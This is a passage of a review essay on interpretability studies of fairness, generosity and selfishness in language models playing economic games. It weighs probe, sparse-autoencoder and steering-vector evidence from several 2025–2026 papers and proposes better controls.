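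FairSteer's probes were over 90% accurate in the middle layers. When a probe detects bias, FairSteer adds a vector made from 110 pairs of biased and unbiased answers. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a large set of questions that test for bias from 71% to 90% and hardly affected its general knowledge. The study is fairly thorough by the standards above, since it uses probes to detect bias, changes the model's behaviour, checks for side effects and tries several kinds of task.

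But it reads and changes stereotyping, which is different from fairness in dividing money. A model could treat every age group identically and still keep $99 of every $100 it was asked to divide, or it could always split the money evenly between two players and still assume that the older one had forgotten the meeting.

### Generous and selfish prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed search inside a model that is dividing money, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divide $100 in a dictator game by replying with a single whole number, the amount for the other player. They took the model's ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged these amounts weighted by probability, instead of collecting many replies. For example, if the model gave "50" a probability of 60% and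 "40" a probability of 20%, and its other top tokens weren't valid amounts, its gift would count as $47.50.

The neutral prompt told the model that it was a decision maker paired with another player. Two other versions added one word, making it a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker:

| Prompt | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 46.4% |
| Generous | 49.1% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

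The word "generous" raised giving by less than 3 points, while "selfish" lowered it by 24. So comparing the generous and selfish runs mostly measures the effect of telling this model to be selfish.

To find the features behind the difference, they subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous one. They then scored every feature of a sparse autoencoder by how far this difference points in the feature's direction:

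A = (h generous − h selfish) · d

One pair of prompts could give misleading results, so the researchers wrote eight more. These changed the sum to $20, $70 or $128, replaced "selfish" with "egoistic" or "generous" with "prosocial", or asked the model to "allocate" the money instead of dividing it. A feature had to be among the 1,000 highest-scoring active features in its layer for all nine pairs and point the same way each time. Of the features that passed, the researchers kept the 2,048 with the highest average scores.

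The chosen features are a tiny fraction of the roughly 8.4 million searched. The autoencoder has 64 features for every activation, or 262,144 per layer. The chosen features were most common in the middle of the model, peaking around layer 20.

### What are these features?

Zhang and colleagues sorted the features in two ways. One borrows a distinction from psychology between quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They took 90 questions that call for direct judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. If a feature was active on S₁ of the direct questions and S₂ of the reasoning questions, its score was

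D = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₂ + S₁)

A feature active on 10 direct questions and 30 reasoning questions scores 20/40, or 0.5. After dropping features that were rarely active on either kind of question, the researchers called the lowest-scoring third System 1 (327 features) and the highest-scoring third System 2 (328 features). The other 1,393 remained unclassified. System 1 features were relatively common in layers 13 to 20 and System 2 features in layers 21 to 26.

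They caution that these labels describe activity on test questions and don't imply that the model thinks in two ways, as people are said to. Some of the "System 2" features may also have more to do with numbers or money than with deliberation, because the mathematics problems are full of quantities and prices, such as how many dollars a woman earns from selling duck eggs. Features like that would matter in a game where the answer is a number of dollars.

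For the other classification, the researchers compared the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes with word lists. A single match was enough for a label. The fairness list has 17 entries, including "split", "equal", "half", "50" and "share", and the self-interest list has 23, including "zero", "keep", "minimal" and "everything". Other lists covered positive and negative emotion.

Of the features that matched one of the two strategy lists, 67.4% were labelled self-interested and 32.6% fairness. The fairness features were mostly System 2, while the self-interested ones were in both groups. Among features with an emotional label, 89.9% were negative.

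The percentages depend heavily on which words are on the lists. The fairness list includes "middle" and "part", so a feature that promotes "intermediate" and "middle" counts as a fairness feature. The self-interest list includes "small", "poor" and "cannot". A feature that promotes "split" and "50" is a better candidate for a fairness feature, although it could be helping the model write an answer it has already computed.

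### Changing the features

Patching shows that some of these features affect the gift. When the researchers ran the selfish prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the generous run, the model gave more. The reverse swap made it give less. Swapping only the 655 classified features had nearly the same effect as swapping all 2,048.

Most of the effect came from the System 2 features. These are the results when the researchers put values from the selfish run into the generous one:

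| Features changed | Fall in giving |
|---|---|
| System 2 | 10.3 points |
| System 1 | 1.0 point |
| Random unclassified features, equal in number | 0.6 points |

The two prompts were 27 points apart, so the System 2 features could account for almost 40% of the difference. Features labeled as strategic also had a large effect, while those labeled as emotional had little, which suggests that the model's choice didn't depend mainly on something like guilt or pleasure.

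The comparison with random features is useful but could be better controlled. The random set had as many features as the System 2 set, but its values may not have differed as much between the two runs. Swapping values that barely differ will have little effect, whatever the features represent.

To steer the model, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 features into one vector per layer, weighting each feature by how much its activity differed between the generous and selfish runs. They added multiples of these vectors while the model answered the neutral prompt. Steering in the generous direction moved the gift toward an equal split, steering in the selfish direction moved it toward zero, and larger multiples had larger effects.

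They then used the same vectors, without adjusting them, in other games. In the trust game, the model has $100 and chooses how much to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. Without steering, the model sent 16.4% on average. Steering it toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and steering it toward selfishness lowered it to 2.8%.

In a public goods game with three other players, steering raised or lowered the model's contribution in the same way. In the ultimatum game, the generous direction raised the model's offers and the lowest offer it would accept, while the selfish direction lowered both. The vectors also had the expected effect in dictator games where the recipient got either 25 cents or four dollars for each dollar given.

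As a placebo test, the researchers steered the model while it answered three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball ($1). The others are about machines that make widgets and lily pads that cover a lake. Steering hardly changed the answers, so the vectors don't simply make the model produce larger or smaller numbers.

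### How well does this study do on the four tests?

Its strongest evidence comes from changing the model's behaviour. The researchers adjusted the features in two ways and in both directions, and the size of the gift changed as they predicted each time. Few claims about a model's motives have this kind of support.

The evidence that fairness can be read from the model's features is weaker. The chosen features distinguish prompts that contain "generous" or "prosocial" from prompts that contain "selfish" or "egoistic", which a program could do by searching for those words. The eight extra pairs don't help, because every one contains such a word. To show that the features carry information about divisions, the researchers could have tested whether the features respond differently to a 50/50 split and a 90/10 split in text that doesn't describe anyone's character.

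This objection may still apply to steering under the neutral prompt. That prompt contains neither word, but the vectors come from the difference those words made, so adding them may be another way of telling the model to be selfish. A model that follows such an instruction in one game will probably follow it in others.

This leaves open why the model gives away 46.4% when the prompt doesn't assign it a character. The features may produce that choice too, or they may matter only when the prompt assigns one. Switching them off under the neutral prompt would help to show which. If the model still gave away nearly half, its normal behaviour would have to come from something else.

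Three puzzles are a small and easy test for side effects. Each has one correct answer and usually one tempting wrong answer. If the model is confident of either, a moderate push toward higher numbers might not change its answer. Questions with no right answer would be more sensitive, and Zhang and colleagues included two. In one, the model divides $100 between a safe and a risky investment, and in the other, between today and next year. They chose these because people's social preferences may be related to their attitudes to risk and time, and they don't treat them as placebos. They show the results only in a graph and state no conclusion. If steering changed these answers too, the vectors would be affecting how readily the model parts with money even when nobody else is involved.

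The transfer to other games is impressive for a vector built from a one-word difference in one game, but the games are very similar. Each prompt states the model's role and requires "ONLY an integer x" as the answer, and most define x as money the model gives up and the rest as money it keeps. None of the games involves negotiating or dividing goods that people value differently. The study also covers only one model, a small one from 2024.

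### Has anyone else found fairness in a division?

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, looked inside a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, as it responded to offers in an ultimatum game. The proposer had 100 tokens of currency and offered the model between 10 and 100 of them. Without any intervention, the model began to accept offers above 30.

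They trained a linear probe on the activations to predict whether the model would accept, and labelled acceptance "high altruism". They report 82% accuracy on new trials from this game and a lottery game. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well the size of the offer alone predicts the answer. A rule that accepts only offers above 30 should predict this model's answers very well, so a probe could reach 82% just by detecting the size of the offer.

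Steering with the probe's direction moved the model's lowest acceptable offer to values between 30 and 60. At the upper end, the model rejected an even split, which a responder following the Fehr–Schmidt formula would never do. The direction may simply make the model more or less likely to answer "accept".

Fan and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, and Claude wrote descriptions of its features. The most active features during the game had descriptions such as "Economic tradeoffs and payoff structures in social contexts" and "Formal offer and counteroffer language in negotiations". These show that the model recognises the type of situation it is in. The feature the researchers used to steer altruism wasn't among the ten most active when the model played normally. A researcher can therefore change a decision by turning up a feature that played little part in it before.

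The broadest search for something called fairness is *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The researchers used a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each, plus a similar number that only broke social conventions. They then computed a fairness direction by subtracting the average activations on the social-convention scenarios from those on the fairness scenarios. An advantage of this method is that the direction isn't just a contrast between good and bad behaviour.

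They tested the five moral directions on human-labelled Reddit posts that they had not used to build the directions. All five separated the relevant posts from the others in all seven base models, which had learned only to predict text. This suggests that the directions form before a model is trained as an assistant. The separation was modest. In the best base model, a relevant post scored higher than an unrelated one about 66% of the time on average across the five directions, compared with 50% for guessing.

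Steering worked more reliably. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily as the steering got stronger. Moderate steering preserved performance on a general knowledge test, and the effects carried over to a questionnaire about personal values and a question about political views. Yu and colleagues therefore have evidence on all four tests.

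But their concept of fairness is too broad for questions of division. The questionnaire score averages items about equality with items about proportionality, the principle that people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute. Suppose Ada does three quarters of a job and Ben does the rest. Under equality they each get half the pay, but under proportionality Ada gets three quarters. A model that agreed more with both principles would get a higher fairness score, but we wouldn't know how it would divide the money.

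Other steering work on economic games, such as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), targets altruism rather than a fairness standard like equality or envy-freeness. None of these studies looks for a representation of such a standard in a model as it divides goods.

The pirate task from Han and colleagues would be a good place to look for a representation of envy. Suppose a pirate values its own share at 60, and the other three shares at 50 each in one version and at 90, 40 and 20 in another. The pirate gets 60 out of 210 both times, which is more than a quarter, but only the second version gives it a reason for envy. Researchers could train a probe on many such pairs, test it on new goods, and compare it with a baseline that uses only the largest number in the prompt. The evidence that the model represents envy and uses it to judge a division would be much better if steering along the probe's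 direction changed whether the model accepted the second version, but not its answer when asked to add up the same numbers.

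## Is it fairness that was found, or generosity?

Adding the right vector to a model's activations can make it give away more money, but this doesn't show what the vector represents. When Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward generosity, it also demanded more from the other player in the ultimatum game, which a purely generous player wouldn't do. An even split can come from a concern for equality, from generosity, from a lack of selfishness or from a habit of answering "half". These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations.

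### Four explanations for an even split

A model with a preference for equality should raise its gift until both players have the same amount, and then stop. It should also refuse low offers. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, if steering raised α, the dislike of having less than the other player, from 0.125 to 0.5, the model's lowest acceptable offer would rise from 10 to 25 out of 100.

Generosity means valuing the other player's money for its own sake. In its simplest form, a generous player has the utility

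U = x + λy

where x is what the player gets, y is what the other player gets and λ is the weight on the other player's money. Half isn't special in this formula. A dictator with λ above 1 gives everything away. A responder who accepts s out of 100 has a utility of s + λ(100 − s), which is more than the zero from refusing, so a generous responder accepts any offer.

A vector might instead only remove selfishness. Both the gift and the lowest acceptable offer would then rise, but only to the model's normal levels. If the vector instead strengthens a habit of answering "half", every answer should move toward 50.

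The explanations are easier to tell apart when the players value things differently. Suppose the model divides four apples and four pears. An apple is worth 3 points to the model and 1 to the other player, and a pear is worth 1 point to each. If each gets two of each fruit, the model has 8 points and the other player 4. If the model keeps only two apples and gives away everything else, each has 6. These are the predictions as steering gets stronger:

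| What the vector strengthens | Gift out of 100 | Gift when each unit given becomes four | Lowest acceptable offer | Apples and pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for equality | Rises to 50 and stops | Moves to 20 | Rises toward 50 | 6 points each |
| Generosity | Can rise to 100 | Can rise to 100 | Falls to zero | Can give away everything |
| Lack of selfishness | Rises to the model's normal gift | Rises to the model's normal gift | Rises to the model's normal minimum | Keeps less, with no particular division |
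| Habit of answering "half" | Moves to 50 | Moves to 50 | Moves to 50 | Two of each fruit per player |

(In the third column, a gift of 20 makes the players equal because it becomes 80 and leaves the model with 80.)

### A vector built from moral dilemmas

In *Persona Vectors in Games* (March 2026), Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from moral dilemmas instead of money games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas about situations like giving to charity, helping coworkers and volunteering. Qwen answered each dilemma under ten instructions, five encouraging self-sacrifice and five encouraging self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer's altruism from 0 to 100.

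The researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested answer scored below 50. The vector is the average difference in activations between the two answers in these pairs. While the model played, they added β times the vector at layer 20 of 28.

Without steering, the model gave away $15 of $100 on average in the dictator game. With steering at β = 3, it gave away $55. An average above half means that some gifts were more than $50, which a player who only wanted equality would never give. But the average would also be $55 if nine gifts in ten were $50 and the tenth was $100, so the vector could mostly move the model to an equal split and occasionally make it give everything. The individual gifts would show whether this happened.

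Sun and Zhang also built the vector in a way that favours generosity over equality. They defined altruism as benefiting others, often at a cost to oneself, without expecting anything in return. None of the five altruistic instructions mentions equal shares, and one of the five self-interested instructions tells the model to stress "reciprocity and fair exchange". Steering toward altruism could therefore move the model away from fair exchange, which is one ordinary idea of fairness.

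### Why did strong negative steering raise offers?

Subtracting an altruism vector should make a model keep more for itself, and the model did keep slightly more as β fell to −2. When β fell below −2, its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. The risk of refusal can't explain the rise in the dictator game, because the recipient there can't refuse.

Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, so that subtracting one doesn't add the other. Their measurements give this some support, since the self-interested instructions produced about the same ratings and position along the vector as no instruction at all. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, offer the related explanation that positive steering can amplify a process that is already active, while negative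 steering can only suppress it. Both ideas explain why negative steering has a weak effect, but neither explains why it would raise the gift.

Strong steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning. At extreme values of β, Sun and Zhang found that the model gave reasons that didn't match its choice and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. A model damaged in this way might sometimes fall back on a common answer such as 50. If it normally gave $10 but answered $50 a quarter of the time, its average gift would rise to $20.

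Damage seems a more likely explanation than a new concern for fair exchange, which could arise if strong negative steering amplified whatever the "fair exchange" instruction added. The model's responses didn't focus more on fairness. At β = −3, it used the word "utility" 1.5 times per response in the dictator game, compared with 0.2 times without steering, and it argued for keeping as much as possible. Rebuilding the vector without that instruction would test these explanations.

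### A responder who asks for more

The altruism study didn't test an ultimatum responder. Zhang and colleagues did, and positive steering raised the lowest offer their responder would accept. That increase is hard to explain by generosity alone, but a concern for equality would explain it. If the model normally accepts less than half, removing selfishness or strengthening a habit of answering "half" could also explain the increase.

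Both teams call their subject altruism, but their vectors may represent different things. The first may well represent mainly selfishness with the sign reversed, because the word "selfish" accounts for about 90% of the difference in giving between the prompts behind it. Sun and Zhang's may mainly represent self-sacrifice, since Qwen behaved much the same with self-interested instructions as with none.

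The results of Zhang and colleagues' other games are harder to explain as aiming for equality. In the trust game, where each dollar sent triples, sending $25 would leave both players with $75 before any money came back. Under positive steering, the model sent $43.20, which left it with $56.80 and the other player with $129.60. That gap is larger than when the model sent $16.40 without steering. A model that expected to get money back could still be aiming for equality, so this result isn't decisive.

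A model's expectations of others may also have their own representation. Sun and Zhang built another vector for expecting altruism from others, and it changed Qwen's predictions about the other player more than the altruism vector did. Steering with each vector separately in the trust game could help show whether a model sends more because of altruism or because of an expected larger return.

The dictator games where the recipient got more or less than a dollar for each dollar given are a better test of equality. Positive steering raised the gift in these games too, with similar results for multipliers from 0.1 to 10. At a multiplier of ten, a gift of about $9 leaves both players with the same amount, so raising the gift would reduce inequality only if the unsteered model gave less than that. A gift that small would be surprising from a model that gives $46 in the ordinary game, but Zhang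 and colleagues show the gifts with multipliers only in graphs and state no averages.

The vector might also look prosocial only because it favours higher numbers, or numbers near 50. In every social game that Zhang and colleagues used, the model states how much it gives, sends or contributes, or the least it will accept, so the generous or fair response is a higher number. Asking the dictator how much it keeps would be a stronger control than the three arithmetic puzzles, because a prosocial vector should then lower the answer.

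### Why can a vector fail with another prompt?

A steering vector is an average of differences between activations, and those differences may point in different directions. Suppose a model has only two activations. In dilemmas about money, the altruistic answer differs from the selfish one by (4, 0), and in dilemmas about time it differs by (−2, 1). The average difference is (1, 0.5). Adding this vector pushes the model toward the altruistic answer about money but slightly toward the selfish answer about time, because the vector's dot product with (−2, 1) is −1.5.

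Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this kind of failure happens. They built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and tested them on multiple-choice questions. The average effect was in the intended direction, but in about a third of cases steering made the intended answer less likely. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked better for behaviours whose examples pointed in similar directions.

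The researchers also used seven kinds of prompt to build vectors from the same questions. The vectors had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but they worked about equally well on average. So two vectors can both change a behaviour without being the same representation of it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple for the behaviour a researcher wants to change. The evidence comes from one old model, but the same problem could affect fairness, which covers several standards that often conflict.

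A vector can also change giving without representing any attitude to giving. Vectors for emotions did this in Qwen3-32B. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Ma used vectors for the player's demographic traits to shift giving in the dictator game. Ma's *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026) appears to be the latest version of *Steering Prosocial AI Agents*.

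Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a more extreme dependence on wording in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium, the outcome where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

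When asked only for an action, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen2.5 models cooperated in all 50 rounds against copies of themselves. The researchers then disguised the game and replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", keeping the incentives the same. The three models' cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%, so their apparent preference for cooperating depended on the wording.

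In Llama-3-8B, the researchers found one direction that controlled whether the model cooperated. By setting the activations' component along it to different fixed values, they moved the probability of cooperating from zero to 92.5%. When they rebuilt the vector from three new sets of prompts, the new vectors almost matched each other but were nearly perpendicular to the original. At the highest value, the new vectors raised the probability of cooperating to 51% at most. The original vector gave steady control in only one of three other games. A researcher who had started with the new prompts could have concluded that this layer has no such direction.

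### What a feature's label establishes

A vector is named for the examples used to build it, and the name can be a poor guide to what the vector does. Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness. With stronger steering, Qwen's answers were more forgiving according to the model that rated them. But in trust games after a betrayal, Qwen sent the other player less money, typically around $30, and described this as a careful way to rebuild confidence.

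Labels for sparse autoencoder features have a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes three claims that researchers often conflate, even though evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The claims are that a feature's description predicts when it is active, that the feature is useful for changing the model's behaviour, and that it is part of the computation the model normally performs.

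Even a successful intervention can mislead, because it may change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. The survey describes a direction in which one part tracks a concept but can't affect the output, while another part can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the whole direction carries the concept's signal into the normally inactive part, which changes the answer. Similarly, a direction could track whether a division is equal and change a gift when patched, even though the model's ordinary gifts don't depend on it.

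Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that a feature's association with an answer can differ greatly from its effect on that answer. They had Gemma 2 9B complete the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the model's answers. Switching off the top feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised it from 34.9% to 40.3%, so the 23rd feature had been making that answer less likely.

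The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, but it also appeared in their wider results. Across four combinations of models and autoencoders, linear probes correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower an answer's probability in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activations, were correct in 91% to 97%. The probes may have done worse than chance because they predict no change for a feature that is inactive at the one position they read.

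Zhang and colleagues labelled features in Llama-3.1-8B as fairness features based on the tokens those features promote, but a feature that promotes "50" might instead reflect a habit of answering "half". When they patched features by label, they changed the fairness features together with the more numerous self-interest features, so the large effect they found could have come mostly from the self-interest features. Patching only the fairness features, in a game where the equal gift isn't 50, would test the label directly.

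### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The same caution applies to a claim about how Llama-3-8B plays games. *When Cooperation Becomes Betrayal* (Yanjiang, 2025) summarises an early version of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's paper, reporting that probes could read the opponent's past moves with 96% accuracy but the equilibrium action with no more than 56%. This suggested that the model encodes what the other player did but encodes the best reply poorly.

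Lekeas and Stamatopoulos have since withdrawn the equilibrium figure, because it mixed data from two versions of their code. The current paper reports no replacement. The model favoured defecting on all 100 test prompts, so there was no difference in its choices for a probe to learn. The probe for the opponent's history is now 100% accurate at every layer, but the test was trivial. Within each prompt, the opponent had made the same move in every round, so the probe only had to tell two uniform histories apart.

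The researchers also read the model's leaning after each layer. Llama-3-8B leaned toward defecting for most of its layers, then toward cooperating, and finally back toward defecting. They claim that the final leaning matches how three models of different sizes behave when they reason before choosing, but their own results contradict this. Llama-3-70B's final leaning was 82% toward cooperating, yet it almost always defected after reasoning.

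*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides better evidence from Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Probes on the models' activations predicted both the opponent's strategy and the equilibrium more accurately than simple baselines did. Similar predictors trained directly on the numbers in the prompt did almost as well on the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves, but were near chance on the equilibrium. The activations therefore contained something the models had worked out.

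The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, a model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the opponent's strategy as decoded by the probe. When the researchers steered the models toward a different belief about the opponent in repeated games, the models' choices shifted in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Similarly, a probe that could tell an equal division from an unequal one would not show whether the model uses that distinction when it makes a choice.

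### Bargaining over several goods

None of these studies steers a model during a multi-turn negotiation over several goods. Sun and Zhang's games are one-shot and anonymous, and Zhang and colleagues' model answers each game with a single number. *MetaSteer* (2026) comes somewhat closer because, alongside the dictator and ultimatum games, it tests steering in 1,210 social scenarios where each choice determines what happens next. But in these scenarios it steers towards prosocial, self-interested or antisocial behaviour, not towards a standard for dividing things.

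*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's internal concepts through 250 repeated games against five kinds of opponent. Five of the seven groups of concepts appeared whatever the opponent did. Concepts related to exploitation were rarest against an opponent that always defected, where mutual defection left nobody to exploit. Most of the concepts the researchers read from the model's activations in a round didn't appear in its written reasoning for that round. Similar methods could show whether a negotiating model represents being treated unfairly without mentioning it.

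A vector that works on a single question might also work less well in a long negotiation. Sobotka and colleagues scored how closely changes in a model's internal beliefs followed the rules of probability. In repeated games, that score fell below half its starting value by round 10.

Ada and Ben's negotiation over price and delivery date would distinguish some of the explanations. Suppose Ada's agent would normally get her the price she wants and give Ben the date he wants, for 80 points each. A vector that strengthened a concern for equality should not change this deal. One that strengthened a habit of answering "half" could move both issues to the middle, and each of them would lose 30 points. A generosity vector could make the agent give up the price as well, and Ada would lose 80 points while Ben gained 20.
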